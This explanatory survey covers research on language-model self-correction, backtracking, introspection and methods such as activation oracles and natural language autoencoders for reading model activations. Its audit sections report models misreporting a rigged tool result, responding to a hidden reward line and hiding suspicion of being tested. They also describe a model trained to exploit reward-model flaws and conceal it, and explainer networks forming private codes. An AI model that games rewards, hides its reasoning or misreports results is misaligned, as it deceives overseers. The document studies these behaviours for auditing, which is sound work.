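An ordinary reasoning mistake is harder to spot than a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability, because it stays on topic and looks much like a correct step. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models of the time could fix such mistakes on their own. They had each model answer a question, review its answer and answer again.

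On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revising its answers, and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some of the earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%.

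Whether revision helps depends on more than the number of mistakes it fixes. If a model gets a share $a$ of questions right at first, then fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

At its starting accuracy, GPT-4 gives about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so revision improves its accuracy only if the model is more than about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues found that models couldn't judge their own reasoning well enough to do this.

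They also showed why a fair test has to account for the extra computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another's answers, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and leaves the model to find the reasoning. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 often write "Wait" and try another approach before they answer, which researchers call backtracking. Backtracking happens without a separate request, unlike the revisions in the 2023 tests.

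### Where does backtracking come from?

Some of what a model uses to backtrack may exist before it learns to reason at length. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had finetuned on reasoning examples. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracks. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at these positions to get a direction, much as in concept injection.

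Steering the reasoning model with the direction from the base model made it backtrack about as readily as steering it with its own direction. The two directions are also similar (their cosine similarity is about 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way). But neither direction made the base model backtrack. Finetuning seems to have repurposed a representation that the base model already had.

The direction doesn't simply make "Wait" more likely as the next word. When the researchers read the base model's direction with the logit lens, backtracking words didn't stand out. Ward and colleagues suspect it represents something more abstract, but they couldn't say what. The direction is also present in much ordinary reasoning text and doesn't reliably predict where the model will backtrack, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Adding random noise to the activations also increased the use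 of "Wait", though less than adding the direction did. Because the researchers measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", their results don't show whether the extra backtracking corrected anything.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how backtracking affects answers. Steering that suppressed backtracking made models slightly less likely to recover from a wrong answer. Steering in the opposite direction made recovery slightly more likely, probably by lowering the model's confidence in its answer. These results suggest that backtracking helps models correct their mistakes a little.

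### Backtracking without words

A model can change course without showing it in the text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, February 2026) examined Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune reported that GPT-6 Astra uses this technique, which is called recurrent depth.

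Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of loops, so it can produce an answer after any of them. This let the researchers read its top answer at each of 30 steps without a probe. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions. In one, Huginn had to identify what starfish are, given that they aren't fish despite their name. It first spread its probability over the options, then settled on "fish", and later switched to the right answer, "echinoderm".

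Cui and Ye count a case as backtracking if one option leads for at least three steps in a row, another then leads for at least three, and the model ends on the second. The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of reversals, the option the model gave up was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The model also took 54% more steps to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

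The higher accuracy may not be due to backtracking, since the questions on which Huginn backtracks may differ from the others. Only 52% of the reversals ended on the right answer, and judging how much they helped also requires knowing how often the model abandoned a right answer. In the study's breakdown of abandoned answers, wrong options account for the full 100%, so either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown leaves those cases out.

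### How often does reflection change a wrong answer?

When models reason in words, most of their checking confirms their first answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used another model to mark each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and treated the text between one such point and the next as a reflection.

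Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. If a model's first answer were wrong on 20% of problems, for example, a gain of 3 points would mean that reflection removed about one error in seven. The study also doesn't count mistakes that a model catches before its first answer. Even a small gain is an improvement on 2023, when revision usually lowered accuracy, although those models revised in response to a new prompt.

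Training on long reasoning texts helps mainly by improving a model's first answer. Kang and colleagues finetuned two models on solutions cut off at different points, from just after the first possible answer to just after the sixth, keeping the amount of training text equal. Training on the longest solutions instead of the shortest raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Almost all of this gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the extra reflections in longer solutions expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

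d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more sceptical. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, collected over a million reasoning texts along the way, and had GPT-4o mark those in which the model changed its strategy. It found a change in only 6.31%, and changes didn't become more common or more useful as training went on. In the smallest model, texts with a change reached the right answer 2.57% of the time, against 16.44% for the others.

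That last comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the smallest model's changes occurred on sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a change. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. Even that gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, since a model may change strategy because its first approach is going badly. The study also reports two incompatible rates for DeepSeek-R1 on the same set of problems, about 5% and at most 0.25%, so its findings are most reliable for the small models.

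In the same study, prompting the smallest model to reconsider raised its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. This fits the formula for revision, although it seems to contradict the 2023 results. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that was right two thirds of the time would lose about 8 percentage points at the same rates.

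### The same mistake under another name

A model may leave a mistake in place because it doesn't know better, or because it never uses what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by presenting the same mistake in two ways. In one version the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the experimenter prefills the model's own reply with "The answer is 3". Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

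$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the user's message}}$$

Fourteen open models without reasoning training often corrected a user's mistake but let the same mistake stand in their own reply. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models evidently had the ability to fix these mistakes, since adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning switched on.

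Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that could begin a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models themselves showed little or no blind spot. Unlike in the steering experiment, imitation produced successful corrections, perhaps because the model could already fix the mistakes and no continuing disturbance interfered.

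Models leave some of their own mistakes uncorrected partly because their activations differ along one direction depending on whether a mistake is in the user's message or the model's reply. Steering two small models towards the "user" side of this direction made them correct more of the mistakes in their own replies. The word "Wait" also prompts corrections, but it barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference depends on who made the mistake or on where it appears. Location could matter because a model that has just written a complete answer may end its reply there, whereas a user's message requires a response.

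The mistakes in this test are also planted. Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had made themselves and failed to correct. When Tsui presented these as a user's mistakes, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to fix at least that share, but it is far below what the planted mistakes suggest. Gemma likewise endorsed most of its own trivia errors.

Making a model more likely to change its answer also has a drawback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies what models do when a user challenges an answer. In Qwen3-4B, steering stopped the model from giving up right answers under pressure (the rate fell from 6.1% to zero), but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy didn't change. Steering along two other directions produced the same trade-off, much as steering in the puzzle model of Nwadike and colleagues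 fixed some answers and spoiled others.

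## Can models be trained to explain their own internals?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of how it had added 36 and 59, and its training had included no check of such explanations against the model's actual computation. Researchers can add this check by running an interpretability experiment on a model and then training a model to describe the result in words.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for three types of question. A model that the researchers call the explainer learns to answer the questions, and the experiments supply the correct answers.

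| Question | Source of the correct answer | Simplified training example |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature encode? | Published labels for SAE latents | A vector active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris": "city names" |
| What would this intervention change? | Activation patching | "Paris is the capital of", with an activation copied in from the same sentence about Rome: the output would change to "Italy" |
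| Did this part of the input matter? | Running the model again without it | An exam question with the hint "The answer is B": without the hint, the answer would change to "C" |

For the first two questions, the researchers insert the vector into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word. Training then minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\text{explainer}}(E_q \mid q)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question and $E_q$ is the answer from the experiment. The loss falls as the explainer gives that answer a higher probability. The model it describes, called the target, doesn't change.

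Training made both models much better at explaining their own internals. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing features of its own that it hadn't seen in training, as judged by a language model against the published labels. The untrained model scored 40, and copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59. Qwen3-8B exactly predicted what a patch would do to its output 5% of the time before training and 64% after. Its accuracy at predicting the effect of removing a hint rose from 9% to 83%. Before training, it predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but it did so in about half.

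The published labels used to score the explainer's descriptions contain errors. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only about 27 of the failures to the explainer and over 40 to faulty or vague labels. One published label described a feature as technical terms about computing, while the explainer correctly described it as phrases that draw a contrast, such as "rather than".

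### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

If explainers use privileged access, a model should explain itself better than another model with the same training can explain it. Li and colleagues found this in most of their comparisons.

| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Another model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
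| Predicting the effect of a patch | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Predicting the effect of a patch | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3-8B) |

Size didn't make up for the difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1 at describing the features of its smaller relative.

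But a closely related model can explain the target's features as well as the target can, or better. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 and Gemma itself scored 43. Explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. On the same text, Llama-3-8B's activations point in almost the same direction as Llama-3.1-8B's, while Qwen's are nearly unrelated to them, so Qwen first has to learn to translate between the two. This would also explain why Llama needs so little training data. Trained on 0.8% of the features, it reached 71 to 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached 24 to 66%.

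On the patching task, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes exactly when the researchers trained it without showing it the inserted activation. Llama did worse at predicting Qwen's outcomes even with the activation. Likewise, Llama without the activation predicted its own outcomes better than Qwen did with it (45.2% against 41.7%). So most of a model's advantage in explaining itself on this task must come from something other than reading the activation. An explainer that started as a copy of Qwen probably still completes sentences much as Qwen does, which helps it guess Qwen's answers. On the hint task, it may answer the question as if the hint weren't there.

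This kind of self-simulation doesn't count as privileged access under Li's definition, because the rival explainer could run the same simulation. But in these experiments, Llama couldn't run Qwen on the question without the hint. The patching and hint results therefore show that a model has useful information about its own behaviour, but not that it gets this information by inspecting its computation. The feature descriptions are better evidence of reading activations, because the explainer is given almost nothing except the vector.

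### What can a model recover from an activation when asked?

Each of these explainers learned to answer one type of question. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. They told a chat model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, recorded its activations during a conversation and trained a second model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

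In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training by adding yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the model predicts the words just before or after those the activations came from. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text. They call the resulting models activation oracles.

An oracle could succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that (text inversion), but anyone who had the text could do the same. The researchers therefore tested the oracles on facts that the text didn't contain. In one test, they used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

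In another test, the researchers trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave them only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked each model's oracle for details such as the person's favourite food or sport. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The open models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions, so their oracles missed most of what the models had learned. The researchers suspect that the activations for the name alone don't reliably contain this information.

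The oracles were trained only on the original models, before those models learned the secrets or the biographies. The oracles couldn't have remembered the answers, so any above-chance accuracy must have come from information in the activations. This makes their low scores more informative than high scores on ordinary text would be.

Oracles are also often wrong in ways that users can't easily detect. Their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty, so they answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes partial improvements, such as giving oracles activations from several layers and training them on text the target model generated.

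### How does a natural language autoencoder work?

A question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may find "yes" plausible whatever the activation contains. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this because they work without a question or an answer key, and unlike the Jacobian lens they produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them for three Claude models and several open ones. Training repeats four steps:

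1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record one activation $h$ from a middle or late layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives the activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the explanation and predicts the activation.
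4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that led to close reconstructions. The reconstructor also learns to reduce its error.

Together they minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar h\|_2^2\right]}$$

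Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. For example, if always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers now ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first train both copies on these summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning begins. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from changing its way of writing too much. The explanations therefore read like descriptions of thoughts partly because the summaries did, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

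The researchers tested the explanations in five settings where they knew some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation implied by the context. The explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests don't show that an NLA is needed to get this information.

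The reconstructor also allows a causal test. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$$

This worked about half the time, with the model ending the couplet in "mouse" or "house".

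Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the vector might just have promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked to give a random odd number, but its prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often than under a random vector. The edit didn't tell the model which number to choose, so the explanation probably captured a belief that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

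### What did the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 find?

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the NLA explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

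In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

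They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens in the model's replies and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. By comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The share rose when they steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away from that belief.

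This is good evidence that the explanations respond to the model's suspicion, but they can miss it. On the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The randomly sampled tokens often weren't from the relevant passage, but even the explanations at tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. An explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

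Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a known hidden goal. Training had taught it to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could discover the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. The researchers think NLA training brought that knowledge out. This is useful in an audit, but it makes the result weaker evidence about any particular activation, because the verbalizer may have relied on the knowledge in its weights.

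### Why do the explanations contain false statements?

NLA explanations often get details wrong. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens. They recommend reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method. They couldn't run the same check on claims about the model's thinking, which matter most to an auditor.

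The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting false claims from an explanation hurt the reconstruction less than deleting true ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage false claims.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that between 76% and 93% of claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When they repeated the training on three models, both these claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved, but the explanations also became more useful for telling similar texts apart.

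These rates count claims that the source text doesn't support, which aren't always errors about the activation itself. A model may infer something that the text neither states nor implies, and a correct description of that inference would count as unsupported. This can't account for every error, though. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave several other names for him, including Kristopher Ellis.

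Lek and colleagues also show mathematically why a true detail may go unrewarded. Many activations could fit the same explanation, and the reconstructor has to make one guess. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit, the smallest error it can expect is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|_2$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the expected error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward. Yet it can get a reward for a false detail, because naming the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, false claims related to the text contributed more to reconstruction than unrelated false claims did.

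As a partial remedy, Lek and colleagues trained a version using a reward for explanations that help remove noise from a blurred activation. This can reward information like "horizontal". The new version kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

### Which checks can expose a wrong explanation?

An explanation can identify an activation without describing it, much as a registration number identifies a car. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether the text contains enough information to recover the activation, not whether it describes the activation truthfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Its explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates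 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing one at a time to a false alternative and measuring how much the reconstruction score $r$ dropped:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with claim $c$ changed. If the score hardly drops, the reconstruction didn't depend on that claim. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the general meaning.

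A claim can also be false and still matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories with known facts, and in all five standard runs the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a wrong word stood for something else. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed the codes, because dependence on the coded words fell from 53–89% of cases to 8–23%, while dependence on true claims survived. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes did little damage, so they found little evidence of codes, though they think much longer training might produce them.

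A claim may be true and necessary for the reconstruction but still describe something the model never uses, because the reconstructor has to recover the whole activation. As with probes, testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the target model, as in the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty".

Training on an answer key has a similar weakness. The labels for SAE features describe which inputs activate a feature, so an explainer can match them perfectly without learning what the feature does. Patching and removing a hint do test causes, but an explainer may predict the results from surface clues. Li points out that anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Her team retrained the explainer without the activation, which shows how well it can predict the results from such clues and its other knowledge alone.

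### Is this a model explaining itself?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, describes the core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. But a separately trained copy of Claude writes the explanation, and the Claude that produced the activation never receives it. Activation oracles and the explainers of Li and colleagues work the same way. The target model stays frozen while another network learns to describe it, and researchers pass the target's stored activations to that network.

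These methods show that a network can put some of the contents of an activation into words, but not that a model can do this for itself while it works. They don't meet Lindsey's internality criterion, which requires the state to influence the report inside the network, because the activation is saved to a file and then passed to the network that describes it.

The separation may be an advantage for an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer could describe an activation honestly even if the target would lie about it, because the verbalizer's reward depends on reconstruction. The verbalizer also receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity than a model answering a follow-up question to infer something the target hadn't considered at the time.

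Training the target model to explain itself would be harder. Li notes that such training can change the model's behaviour, so the explanations in the answer key may stop being true. Researchers would have to keep rerunning the experiments that produced the key. They also don't know whether the training would make the model worse at its other tasks.

Li hopes that a model that understands its own mechanisms could catch an invented fact or a misleading cue before answering, but none of these studies tested that. Li and colleagues scored explanations, and the evaluations of oracles and NLAs measured what those methods could recover or how well they helped an audit. The odd-number experiment came closest because an edit made Opus 4.6 follow the user's request more often, but the researchers chose that edit and already knew which answers were right.

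The computation NLAs require would also make them difficult for a model to use while answering. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a model that checked itself this way at every step would write about that much explanation for each token of its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

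## Can models predict and report their own habits?

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at one token. Users more often want to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it takes risks or backs down when someone disagrees. Researchers can check a model's reports about its habits by running it repeatedly and counting how often it behaves that way.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their own output without first producing that output. For example, one prompt gave the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

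Before finetuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then finetuned each model on 30,000 examples about its own outputs and tested it on new sets of prompts. They also finetuned a second model on the same kind of examples about the first model's outputs. If the first model's knowledge of its own behaviour came only from these examples, the two models should have predicted that behaviour about equally well.

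| Target | Predicts itself | Another model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved GPT-4o predicting its own behaviour. On prompts where its output had changed, its predictions matched the new output 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, so it wasn't only repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

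Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, because a network can't compose a whole story before it produces the first token. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting something more useful, whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

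### Does a model know itself or just resemble itself?

A model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself well without looking inward. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference directly from its probabilities:

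$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better and used its answer to calculate a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$. If model $A$ has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow model $B$'s, even when $B$ is nearly identical, such as a copy trained from a different random start.

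Across 21 open models, the researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for similarity. Even within one model, the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, including for random word sequences with no right answer.

This result is consistent with that of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training in self-prediction. The questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model that had perfect access to its own probabilities might still be right to ignore them when judging which sentence is better English. But Binder and colleagues did not compare a model with a nearly identical one. When Li and colleagues made that comparison for feature descriptions, the nearly identical model did just as well.

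The same issue arises with sampling temperature (how random a model's word choices are). Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. Their example is a model that writes a sentence about elephants and correctly judges from it whether its temperature is high or low.

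In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to showing people a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The four models they tested nearly always reported a high sampling temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Like Li, they require privileged access, meaning that a report counts as introspection only if an outsider couldn't do as well with the same computation or less. They cite the finetuned models of Binder and colleagues as evidence of such access. As with Li's definition, it is doubtful whether self-simulation counts, since an outsider can also run the model.

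### Can a model predict where its reasoning will lead?

Naphade and colleagues, in *Me, Myself, and π*, define introspection in terms of a model's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that it writes token $a$ after text $s$. A model is introspective about some property $f$ if it can accurately compute

$$f(\pi(a\mid s),\ s)$$

directly, without writing out the behaviour first. The property might be the second word of its answer. They call this policy introspection and distinguish it from mechanistic introspection, in which $f$ also depends on the model's parameters. Their benchmark covers only the first kind, so a model could pass it without reporting any activation. It has four tasks:

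- The model predicts a particular word of its answer.
- It predicts how it will decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
- It picks out which version of a question led to its answer.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Without finetuning, models did better on average with their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021), but the results differed between tasks. An entry labelled "Self Introspection" scores 68.7% on the dilemmas, higher than nine of the ten named models, but only 39.1% at picking out the question, lower than eight of them. The paper doesn't explain how this entry was calculated. Models can also do the clue task without introspection, because two copies of a model share the same associations between words. Unlike Song, Mahowald and Hu, the researchers didn't control for similarity between models.

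For the dilemmas, the researchers compared three sets of probabilities: the model's decision after reasoning ($p$), its prediction of that decision ($p'$) and its immediate answer ($p^*$). They measured the distance from $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two sets are identical. In GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned decision than the immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it starts to reason.

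A simpler explanation is that asking for a prediction makes the model hedge toward 50%. Suppose it chooses option A 60% of the time after reasoning. An immediate answer of 90% has a divergence of 0.311 from that result, and a prediction of 70% has a divergence of 0.023. But a model that predicted 50% for every dilemma, without using any information about itself, would have the lowest divergence of the three, at 0.020.

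The proposed mechanism doesn't rule out hedging. In Qwen3-32B, predictions and immediate answers diverged at layer 60. In the researchers' example, the last token's attention weight on itself was 0.059 when the model answered immediately. When the model predicted its decision, the weight fell to 0.008 and attention was spread more widely over the prompt. The researchers call this attention diffusion and conjecture that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as written reasoning would. Their patching experiment showed that the pattern affects the output, but broader attention could produce hedging as easily as foresight. The prediction prompt is also longer, which could by itself spread attention over more tokens.

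### Stating the weights behind a choice

Predicting a decision doesn't explain it. To test explanations, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that the researchers had chosen at random. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five weights between −100 and +100 to say how much five attributes count. The decision-maker picks whichever option $o$ has the higher score:

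$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, on a common scale. This example of a choice between two flats uses invented numbers:

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Adds to A | Flat B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +40 | 0.9 | +36 | 0.4 | +16 |
| Ceiling height | −70 | 0.8 | −56 | 0.2 | −14 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.5 | +10 | 0.5 | +10 |
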